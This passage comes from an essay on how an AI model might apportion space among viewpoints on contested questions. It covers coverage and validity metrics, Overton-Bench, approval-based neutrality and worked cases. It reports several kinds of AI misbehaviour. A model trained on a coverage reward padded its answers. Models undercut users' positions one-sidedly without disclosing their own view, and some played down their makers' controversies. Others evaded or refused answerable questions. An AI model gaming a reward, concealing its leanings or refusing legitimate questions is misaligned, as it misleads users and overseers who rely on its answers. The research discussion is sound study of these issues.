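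Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Because either condition is enough, a false belief as popular as creationism would pass unless the developer added a further restriction, which the definition allows. They warn that a poorly chosen range of reasonable answers can produce false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

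### Coverage and validity

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives two formulas for scoring an answer. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Coverage is the share of supported views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of views in the answer that people support. Suppose people support five views on a question. An answer that includes only three of them has 60% coverage and 100% validity. Another answer adds five more views to those three, but people support only one of the additions, so it has 80% coverage and 50% validity.

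| Answer | Views included | Supported views included | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 3 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| Padded | 8 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% | 4/8 = 50% |

A developer who looked only at coverage would prefer the padded answer. At 300 words, that answer would give each view fewer than 38 words, and half of the 300 would go to positions nobody holds.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured a similar trade-off in creative tasks. In one task, people and models listed unusual uses for everyday objects. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their word choices more random, increased the share of human ideas they matched from 21% to 50%. Validity, the share of the models' ideas that resembled any human idea, fell from 97% to 92%. A second group of people matched 89% of the first group's ideas, and 90% of the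 second group's ideas resembled one from the first. So the models could become much more varied without producing ideas unlike other people's more often than people do. Political views may behave differently, but a small loss of validity could be worth accepting there too.

### How Overton-Bench works

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built Overton-Bench, a test of coverage that gets its list of views from the public. They recruited 1,208 Americans and chose 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about values, such as "Do you believe in God?" For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it. They also said whether they agreed with each of at least ten statements by other participants.

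An algorithm then grouped people who had agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if people in that group rate the model's answer at least 4 on average. Its score on a question is the share of that question's viewpoints it covers, and its overall score is the average over all questions.

For example, the algorithm found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, so it scored 2/6, or 0.33. It scored 0.66 when each viewpoint was weighted by the share of participants who held it. The other seven models covered none of the six.

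Across the 60 questions, the models' difficulty-adjusted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. A model that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have scored 0.17. If a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score would have been only 0.69.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using another model to predict how participants would have rated the answers. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models tested. All three are now out of date. Gemini's result is surprising because its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave both sides more often than any other model in Schaul's test, but an answer can include a left-wing and a right-wing argument and still leave most of ten groups feeling unrepresented. The predictions are also imperfect, and the predicted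 score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.10 higher than the one based on people's ratings.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with Westwood and colleagues' ratings of political slant, and found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). They suggest there may be a trade-off between coverage and neutrality. But with only seven models in the comparison, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

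A bigger weakness is how small the groups are. The 1,208 participants answered three questions each, so about 60 people answered any one question, and only three held the 5% viewpoint on gun control. On gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Several models covered only two of them and scored 0.15, even though about four fifths of the participants held those two viewpoints. Weighting viewpoints by size raised the score to 0.82. Both scores fit a sample of 61 people, with 50 in the two covered groups and one in each of the other eleven. The minimum level of support that Sorensen and colleagues suggest would have removed most of those eleven viewpoints.

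The size-weighted scores avoid this problem but are still discouraging. A model that covered only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight models did worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues think this may be partly because people in a large group disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* measured coverage by breaking real online discussions into separate claims and checking which ones a model's answer included. Models covered fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. This fits the Princeton finding that ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's party when it used memory.

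### Training a model to include more views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* turned coverage into a training signal. Its dataset has about 31,000 social situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. During training, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer lists perspectives and then summarises them for the reader. A program that measures similarity of meaning matches each listed perspective with at most one reference, so two paraphrases can't both count. Each answer then gets a reward:

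reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2).

The coverage part rises in steps, from 0.3 for matching under a fifth of the references to 1.5 for matching at least four fifths. The uniqueness part is highest when no two perspectives repeat each other. An answer that matched four of eight references, repeated nothing and had perfect formatting would score 0.9 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for formatting, a total of 1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the average for their prompt.

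With the uniqueness part included, answer length levelled off during training. When the researchers removed it, the answers kept getting longer because padding produced more matches. But when uniqueness had as much weight as coverage, the model matched the references noticeably less well.

Training raised the Overton-Bench score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to 0.428. The untrained version scored 0.337 when prompted to give multiple perspectives, and GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 0.441 with the same kind of prompt.

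These scores can't be compared with Poole-Dayan and colleagues' results, because the researchers changed the instructions for the model that judges the answers. The judge originally rated whether the whole answer represents the user's view, but now rates whether it contains at least one clear perspective that matches. The change is sensible, because an answer that lists five views can't sound like any one reader's own opinion. But it also suits a model trained to list perspectives. Under the new instructions, an answer scores 3 if the matching view is "diluted, buried, or not central" and 4 if it is clear and prominent enough. The pass mark is 4, so the matching view must reach a minimum level of prominence for the answer to pass.

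The reward doesn't measure validity, so it doesn't penalize a perspective that nobody holds as long as it differs from the others. One published sample answer, about playing video games at work when there is no work to do, gives ten perspectives. They include a duty to contribute to society and a right to privacy, and the separate entries for happiness, the right to leisure and the duty of self-care make nearly the same point. Deducting points for each perspective that doesn't match the reference list would discourage such answers, but it would also penalize real views missing from the list, which another model wrote before people checked it.

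### Measuring space as well as presence

Coverage measures only whether a view appears, not how much space it gets. A simple way to measure space is to count how many words would have to move from one view to another to satisfy a given rule. Divided by the answer's total word count, this number is the total variation distance. The table shows the word count for three 300-word answers to a question that divides the public 80–20.

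| Words for majority and minority | Coverage | Words to move for equal time | Words to move for proportional weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 100% | 0 | 90 |
| 240 and 60 | 100% | 90 | 0 |
| 285 and 15 | 100% | 135 | 45 |

All three answers have perfect coverage, though the last one barely mentions the minority's position.

Research on fair summarisation has dealt with this problem for longer. If a program picks 20 posts to represent thousands, its designers need a rule for how many should come from each group. Abhisek Dash and colleagues, in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2019), found that ordinary summarising programs often under-represented some groups without being designed to. Dash and colleagues considered equal representation, proportional representation and a looser standard borrowed from American employment law, which requires the selection rate for every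 group to be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

Suppose supporters of a policy wrote 60 posts and opponents wrote 40, and the summary has room for 20. Proportional representation gives supporters 12 and opponents 8. Splits of 13–7 and 11–9 also meet the 80% standard, but 10–10 doesn't, because the program would choose a quarter of the opponents' posts and only a sixth of the supporters'. Similar tolerance makes sense for an assistant too, because no reader would notice if a view got 85 words instead of 90.

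Dash's program copied whole posts, so each post in a summary came from a known group. A model that writes its own summary mixes views within a sentence, which makes it harder to count the space each view gets. Yusen Zhang and colleagues tested such summaries in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2024) and found that they represented groups unfairly, as did the summaries people wrote as examples of good work.

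### A threshold that follows from length

A 2023 paper by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced generative social choice, which sets a standard for how a list of k statements should represent a population. Each statement stands for an equal share of the people, so any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of the population has a claim to one. Boehmer and colleagues later extended the approach to statements of different lengths.

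"Cohesive" has an exact meaning here. Suppose a list of five statements represents 100 people, with each statement assigned to 20 of them. The list fails if any 20 people would all rate the same missing statement at 4 or higher but each rate their assigned statement below 4. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the method's five statements.

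This gives a developer a threshold that depends on the length of the answer. If a statement takes 40 words, a 300-word answer fits seven, so the threshold is 1/7, or 14.3%. Of the four views from the first section, with 52, 30, 13 and 5% support, the largest is guaranteed three statements, the second two, and the others none. With 20 more words, the answer fits eight statements, the threshold falls to 12.5%, and the 13% view is guaranteed one. The hidden threshold in a short answer has almost the same value, but here the developer sets it deliberately.

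The guarantee applies to people rather than to views, so splitting one view into two doesn't increase its share. It would also have dealt with the eleven lone participants in Overton-Bench, because at least nine of the 61 people in a group would have to agree before they could claim one of seven statements. The three statements for the largest view shouldn't repeat each other. They can give different reasons for the view, or set out versions of it that its supporters disagree about.

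The method depends on a language model to predict how people would rate statements they have never seen. It also guarantees nothing to even a large minority if its members have little in common. If 30% of people reject a policy for ten unrelated reasons, there may be no statement that enough of them like.

### Approval from both sides

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes judging fairness by asking the people who disagree instead of counting words. Under "maximum equal approval", as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. The table shows how this would work with four possible answers to one question.

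| Answer | Side A approves | Side B approves |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for A | 80% | 30% |
| Covers both but leans towards A | 70% | 55% |
| Gives a good case for each | 60% | 58% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 35% | 35% |

The first step is to drop any answer if another has higher approval from both sides. This removes the refusal, even though both sides approve of it equally. The second step is to choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which is the third. The rule doesn't require equal space, so the best answer may give side B's position more words if it is harder to explain.

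Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. They based their prompts on Reddit posts, from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models answered in their usual way, and GPT-5.4 also wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. Participants rated their approval of an answer from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval), with 0.5 as neutral.

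| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer was the best by Stray's rule on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side's approval of it was only 0.06 lower than for an answer that agreed with them, so a company wouldn't necessarily lose many partisan users by offering balance. Approval of Grok's usual answers was just as even but lower on both sides, which is why the rule requires maximum approval as well as equal approval.

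Some cases are harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". People also rated an answer that took their own side about as fair as a balanced one, so a developer who asks only one side about fairness will learn very little.

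This is good evidence that equal space can satisfy both sides on questions of value. It is weaker evidence about proportional weight, because Stray and colleagues didn't test an answer that gave the larger side more room. They mention that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size. Taken literally, that would be a strange goal when opinion splits 80–20, because it would mean accepting an answer that most of the minority thinks misrepresents them.

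### Where equal approval breaks down

The maximum equal approval rule goes wrong on settled facts. Suppose a plain statement that vaccines don't cause autism wins approval from 90% of the people who accept the evidence and 15% of those who don't, while an answer that gives each side half the space wins 45% from both. The rule selects the second answer, which is false balance. Stray hopes that people who care about accuracy will reject an answer that leaves out important evidence, but in this example more than half of the people who accept the evidence already don't approve of the second answer, and it still wins. The 2026 study didn't face this problem because it used only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon. So someone has to decide whether a question is open before applying the rule.

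Stray would normally have an assistant just say the earth is round, but would include the best arguments for a flat earth if the user believes in one. This is close to Tillson's advice to teachers about discredited claims. The assistant would also need to answer the flat-earth arguments, which equal approval doesn't require.

Strict equality also gives an extreme faction something like a veto. Suppose an answer gets 65% approval in each of two groups that make up 48% of the population apiece, but only 10% in a third group, the remaining 4%, which objects to any answer that takes its opponents seriously. Another answer gets 20% approval in all three groups. The rule picks the second answer, so approval drops from 65% to 20% among 96% of the population in order to rise from 10% to 20% among the other 4%. Faction members who knew how the system worked could also pretend to disapprove until the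 answer moved their way.

Stray argues that repugnant factions still deserve representation, because fairness rests on the equal dignity of people, not the equal worth of their ideas. That is a good reason to describe these factions' positions accurately, but not to let them set the level of approval for everyone else. Stray accepts a cutoff for fringe views and thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups, but doesn't say where the cutoff should be. The 1/k threshold could set that cutoff.

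The result also depends on how the developer draws the sides. In Australia's Voice referendum, some opponents wanted a treaty instead. If they made up a tenth of No voters, and none of them approved of an answer that left the treaty out but 70% of the other No voters did, 63% of the No side would still approve. The answer would look fair despite omitting the treaty supporters' view. Stray and colleagues drew the sides separately for each issue, which is better than using party labels, since views on the death penalty and labour unions turned out to have little to do with whether someone was liberal or conservative. But each issue still had only two sides. For future work, they suggest an algorithm that picks out groups in proportion to their size.

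Stray also proposes training models on predicted approval, much as developers already train them on predictions of which answer people will prefer. A model trained this way might learn to leave out facts that annoy one side, just as the model trained on coverage learned to pad its answers.

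## Which rule should an assistant apply to which question?

Broadcasters and referendum authorities divide time or pages that reach everyone at once. An assistant writes a separate answer for each person, usually in private, so some reasons for the older rules apply more strongly to it and others less.

### Answering one person at a time

Unlike a television viewer, a user can ask a follow-up question, so a view that gets one sentence in the first reply can get a full page in the next. A brief mention is therefore worth more from an assistant than in a broadcast, and exactly equal length matters less. But users can't ask about a view they have never heard of, and many won't ask anything else. When Pew Research Center tracked Google searches in 2025, people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. It is safer to write the first answer as if the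 user will read nothing more.

Because assistants' answers are private, campaigners and candidates also can't enforce the rules as they do in broadcasting. Coughlan could time RTÉ's programmes because everyone could watch them, and an American candidate can claim equal time because the station must record a rival's appearance. A party can't find out what an assistant told a voter. To see ordinary users' answers, the Algorithms+Elections Project had to recruit people willing to install a browser extension, and it let them hide any part of an answer before sharing it. Outsiders have to rely on samples like this one or on figures that developers choose to publish.

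Small leans matter more when one model answers millions of people. The same researchers cite surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the question's wording. Even 8% is about 20 million people. If a lean in one direction changed one in a thousand of their votes, that would be 20,000 votes, roughly 1,300 of them in Florida. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, and *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary conversation had no detectable effect on opinions. A lean towards each user's own party, like the one the Princeton team found, would partly cancel out in a national count.

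Finally, as with distributional pluralism, many answers can be proportional as a group even if no single answer is. Suppose an answer has room for one minor view, and three such views have 6, 3 and 1% support. An assistant could choose one at random for each answer, so that they appear in 60, 30 and 10% of answers. Each user would still see only one of the three, so this method suits a spare sentence at the end better than it suits the main positions.

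A developer would have to build the lottery, because models don't vary their answers enough on their own. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models choosing which patient should receive a transplant mostly settled on one option, and they rarely expressed indecision even when a coin flip was an option.

### Do vaccines cause autism?

Equal time would give 150 words of a 300-word answer to the claim that vaccines are linked to autism, which researchers have tested for decades without finding support. Proportional weight based on public opinion would do only a little better. The blogger Simpson (2026) reports in *New poll on vaccines and autism* that 68% of American adults polled in August 2026 rejected the link, while 32% believed it or were unsure. The claim would then get up to 96 words. A 20% threshold might also let it in, depending on how many of the 32% believe it.

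Probably few people hold firm anti-vaccine views. In *Americans May Be Smarter About Vaccines Than You Think*, Altman (2026) concludes from other polls that only a sliver of the public does, and that the largest group is in a "muddled middle". People who are unsure need the evidence, and they don't have a position that needs its own share of the answer.

Simpson also reports that doubts have grown since 2021. An assistant that followed the polls would have given the claim more space over that time, although the evidence for it didn't improve. Other mistaken beliefs about vaccines are even more common. About half of American parents believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, according to the health research organisation KFF (2026), so a poll-based answer would give that belief half the space.

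If the assistant divides space according to evidence, all three rules give nearly the same result, because only one answer passes any sensible threshold. Asked whether the measles vaccine causes autism, the assistant should say no, describe the main studies and explain why people came to suspect a link, without spending a paragraph arguing for one. A 1998 paper that the journal later retracted started the scare, and signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine.

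An assistant that names supporters of the claim should check what they say now. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime vaccine sceptic, told parents on August 2, 2026 to have their children vaccinated against measles. In a survey later that month, only 31% of Americans said he recommends the vaccine, while 29% said he doesn't (Rozansky, 2026, *About 1 in 3 Americans Say RFK Jr. Recommends Measles Vaccine*).

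### Should assisted dying be legal?

On September 11, 2026, British MPs voted 286 to 270 against an assisted suicide bill for England and Wales, according to Evangelicals Now's *MPs vote against assisted suicide bill*. In June 2025 they had passed an almost identical bill 314 to 291, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords.

Two polls from the same four days in August 2026 seem to contradict each other. Ipsos' *2 in 3 Britons support legalisation of assisted dying in principle* (2026) found that 68% would let a doctor prescribe life-ending medication to a terminally ill patient under certain conditions. Right To Life UK's *UK Poll* (2026), a press release from a group that opposes legalisation, reported in its headline that 82% wanted Parliament to reject legalisation.

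| Basis | Result | Words for legalisation, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos poll | 68% in favour | 204 |
| MPs, June 2025 | 314 to 291 in favour | 156 |
| MPs, September 2026 | 286 to 270 against | 146 |
| Right To Life UK's headline | 82% against | 54 at most |

The headline misrepresents the poll. The 82% agreed that, before considering legalisation, Parliament should make sure nobody would feel driven to assisted dying by poor care. A firm supporter of legalisation could agree with that. An assistant that divides space according to headlines would have cut the supporters' space by almost three quarters because of one badly described question. The Ipsos figure has a weakness too, because the sample stopped at age 75 and left out many of the people closest to the decision.

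Neither poll splits simply into for and against. Fox (2026) reports in *Third of public back assisted dying law only with more palliative funding* that a third of the public wanted the law changed only if funding for end-of-life care rose too. If all of these people are among Ipsos's 68%, only about 35% support legalisation without that condition. Equal time for two sides would hide this conditional support. Equal time for three positions would give each 100 words, and a 20% threshold would probably keep all three.

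Part of the question about assisted dying is empirical. Oregon has allowed assisted dying for terminally ill people since 1997, and it accounts for about 1% of deaths there. In the Netherlands, where the rules are much broader, the figure is above 5%. An assistant can report such facts, along with what researchers know about who asks to die and why. Such facts won't settle how to weigh one patient's wish to die against the risk that another will feel pressured.

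### Which of eight parties should a Swede vote for?

Eight parties won seats in Sweden's election of September 13, 2026. The table divides 300 words among them using the official totals in the Swedish parliament's *Den nya riksdagen efter valet* (2026).

| Party | Seats | Equal time | By seats | 10% threshold, then equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 99 | 37.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Moderates | 70 | 37.5 | 60 | 100 |
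| Sweden Democrats | 62 | 37.5 | 53 | 100 |
| Left | 30 | 37.5 | 26 | 0 |
| Centre | 25 | 37.5 | 21 | 0 |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | 37.5 | 19 | 0 |
| Greens | 22 | 37.5 | 19 | 0 |
| Liberals | 19 | 37.5 | 16 | 0 |
| *Centre-left opposition* | *176* | *150* | *151* | *100* |
| *Government and its allies* | *173* | *150* | *149* | *200* |

The last two rows add up the parties on each side of the contest for government. Equal time and proportional weight both reproduce the near-tie between the two sides. The threshold gives the left half as many words as the other side, because the left's votes were spread over more small parties. It also leaves out five parties that together hold a third of the seats.

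A threshold based on polls would also drop parties close to the share of votes needed to enter parliament, which are the ones someone considering a tactical vote most needs to hear about. Before the election, most forecasts had the Liberals missing the 4% that a party normally needs, but they won 5.4%, according to *Wahlmonitor* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin institute IEP. About 42% of their voters had backed the Moderates in 2022, and the institute thinks many switched tactically, to keep the governing alliance together.

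Equal time works best here. The ballot lists the parties, eight is a manageable number, and a voter who is still choosing gains little from reading more about the biggest party. Each party gets 37.5 words, just under the 40 or so that an unfamiliar view may need, but adding 20 words in total would fix that. The assistant should also ask which issues matter to the user, because a sentence on each party's housing policy will help a voter worried about rent more than eight general descriptions. Parties outside parliament together won less than 2% of the vote, so one sentence saying that others are on the ballot would be enough.

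### Is it wrong to eat meat?

Few people are vegetarian or vegan, but many philosophers think everyone should be. Vegetarians and vegans count in the table as people who think eating meat is wrong, because surveys cover diet far more often than ethics.

| Basis | Words for "not wrong" | Words for "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 150 | 150 |
| American diets, 2023 (5% vegetarian or vegan) | 285 | 15 |
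| Indian diets, 2021 (39% vegetarian) | 183 | 117 |
| Academic philosophers, 2020 (48% to 45%) | 155 | 145 |

Diet is a poor guide to what people believe. Some vegetarians just dislike meat, and some people eat it while thinking they shouldn't. In a 2014 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that 60% of American ethics professors rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. More than a third of the ethics professors had eaten some at their last evening meal.

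A 10% threshold based on American diets would remove the view that eating meat is wrong, which seems like a mistake even to many people who reject that view. The near-even split among philosophers is a good reason to include the view and explain it properly. The split shows that the arguments for the view survive expert criticism, unlike those for a flat earth, although it doesn't prove that the view is correct.

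Evidence can also answer parts of this question. Scientists widely agree that mammals and birds can suffer, and a planned vegetarian diet can be healthy for most adults. The main disagreement is over how much an animal's suffering counts against what people gain from eating it. Many people hold a middle position, that eating meat is acceptable but factory farming isn't.

### A procedure that combines the rules

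No single rule suits all four questions, but an assistant can use the same procedure for each. This procedure combines evidence-based weighting from Wikipedia, comparable space for each side from referendum booklets, and weight-of-evidence statements from research on false balance.

1. Divide the question into parts that evidence could answer and parts that depend on values.
2. Weight the empirical parts by evidence and say how experts divide. Mention a discredited claim only if the user has probably heard it, and explain why it fails.
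3. Give the main positions on the value parts comparable length, detail and strength, with enough words for each one's best reason. Vary the order between users.
4. Name smaller views in a sentence each. A view can qualify through the quality of its arguments as well as the number of people who hold it.
5. State the basis, including whose opinions it counts, where and when.

For a 300-word answer, the results might look like this.

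| Question | Facts and evidence | Main positions | Smaller or discredited views | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and autism | 210 words | None | 65 on where the claim came from and why it fails | 25 |
| Assisted dying | 85 | 165, split three ways | 25 on extending it beyond the terminally ill | 25 |
| Swedish parties | Included in each party's entry | 270, split eight ways | 10 on other parties | 20 |
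| Eating meat | 90 | 150, split two ways | 35 on opposing only factory farming | 25 |

These numbers are a starting point. An argument that takes 90 words to explain should get them even if the other side needs only 70. An assistant should report public opinion but not use it to set the length of any main position. For example, it can tell readers that 68% of Britons support assisted dying without giving supporters' arguments two thirds of the space.

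### Objections to the procedure

**Deciding which parts of a question are factual gives a developer power over the answer.** A developer that lists job losses as the factual part of a minimum wage debate has already helped one side. The danger is greatest when the developer has an interest in the answer, for example on how strictly governments should regulate AI. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down their own makers' controversies more than other companies'. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that a few companies control the major AI products, so users have few alternatives.

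Sharing this power would help more than refusing to divide questions, which wouldn't remove it because an undivided answer still has to put something first. A developer could ask mixed committees like Oregon's to divide the hundred or so contested questions that users ask most. The model would still have to decide how to divide the rest.

**Comparable treatment favours whoever frames the sides.** Even the name of the issue can favour one side. Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026) called the subject "assisted dying", while Evangelicals Now called it "assisted suicide" in its report on the same vote. An assistant can describe the practice plainly in its own voice, as Ipsos did in its question, and use each side's preferred term when presenting that side's case.

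Leaving out a third position is harder to notice. A scoring guide in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) accepts an answer on a contested question if it covers two or more mainstream viewpoints. A for-and-against answer on assisted dying would pass, even though it left out the one-third of the public who want better-funded care as part of the change. The maximum equal approval test would catch some omissions, but only if someone thought to ask people in the omitted camp.

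**Counting opinions entrenches the majority.** The procedure reduces this problem by keeping poll numbers out of the word counts for main positions, but support still helps decide which positions count as main ones. The sentence stating the basis might also sway people. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn that readers may think an answer endorses the current school budget when it only states the amount. "Most people support this" could work the same way. Leaving it out would be worse, because many readers would take equal space to mean equal support. Including views for their arguments protects small minorities better than hiding the numbers would.

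**It is unclear which country's opinion counts.** When a particular government will decide the question, the answer should usually use the opinion of that government's own public and name that public. Polls may not match it exactly. Both British polls included people in Scotland, where the bill on assisted dying would not have applied. Nobody votes on whether eating meat is wrong, so no public has a special claim. A 10% threshold based on diet would drop the vegetarian position for an American and keep it for an Indian. For questions like this, it is better to let arguments decide which views to include and use opinion figures only as information.

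### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher and colleagues would say that these replies improve an answer without making it neutral. They argue that true political neutrality is impossible, partly because the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, so a moderate answer favours moderates. Groups also disagree about which answers are neutral, and doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

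They still encourage developers to approximate neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Joseph Raz. They describe eight ways to do this. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting all reasonable views, or labelling an answer as biased. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating every user alike or publishing a "political nutrition label" that describes the system's leanings. The last is to have many systems with different leanings, so that users can compare them.

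The argument is convincing within its limits. The procedure above is itself an approximation that mainly combines presenting reasonable views with disclosing how the assistant chose them. Fisher and colleagues' framework is less helpful for dividing space, because it covers which technique to use but not how much space each view should get. Having many biased systems is also a weak safeguard for someone who uses only one.

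Their test shows how a general preference for balance can go wrong. They wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the now outdated Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time.

### Why not argue for a conclusion?

Some critics think assistants should weigh the arguments and say which side wins. A good doctor or lawyer does this, and a user who asks for advice may find equal paragraphs for each side useless. Honesty is another reason, because a model that leans toward one side may influence the user whether or not it admits to leaning.

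Pradhan and colleagues provide the best evidence for that last point. They gave six models 220 contested questions, each with two possible answers, and first made the models choose a side. In separate conversations, a user who leaned one way asked for help thinking the question through. The reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the side the model had chosen, and 16% of the time when the user agreed with it. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view.

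Some of a model's criticism of the side it rejects may be fair, since a model that finds one case weaker will choose the other side and point out the weaknesses. But then it should say that it finds that case weaker. Timoneda distinguishes answers that present a position as the model's own from answers that present it as the obvious consensus, and readers can argue with the first kind more easily. Grok 4.6, one of the six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study, reached a verdict in nearly every reply but called it its own opinion in only about 1%.

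The case for silence on values is still stronger as a default. A doctor's advice reaches a few thousand patients, who can get a second opinion from someone trained elsewhere, while one model could give the same moral verdict to millions. Fisher and colleagues point out that people can be swayed by a model even when they know it is biased, which limits how much disclosure helps. Users also don't seem to demand a verdict. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes research in which Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers most and answers that leaned toward the other side least.

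Users who want a real argument can ask for one. All six models in Pradhan and colleagues' study could argue either side of a question at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of the side they had chosen themselves. So an assistant can help a user who supports assisted dying test that view by giving the best case against it, without adding its own opinion.

Openly partisan assistants have a place too. Stray and colleagues accept there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, but they also want some widely used models that people on all sides trust.

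### When should it decline?

Declining can mean refusing to name a winner or refusing to discuss the subject. Refusing to name a winner is a sensible default when someone asks which party to vote for, as long as the assistant still explains what the parties offer. But it doesn't guarantee a fair answer. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies to Pradhan and colleagues. When forced to choose, Sonnet took a strong position on 4% of the questions and Muse on 73%. A user couldn't tell from the missing verdict which model had a strong lean, and that lean might affect which arguments the model chose.

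Refusing to discuss a subject at all is easy to understand and treats every side alike, so Fisher and colleagues rate it well for clarity and fairness. They rate it badly for usefulness and for the user's freedom to find information, and warn that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. An assistant that has to refuse should at least give a reason and suggest another source, since *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that people generally prefer refusals that do. But a Swedish voter who gets only a refusal still has to choose a party, and will probably choose one already familiar from television.
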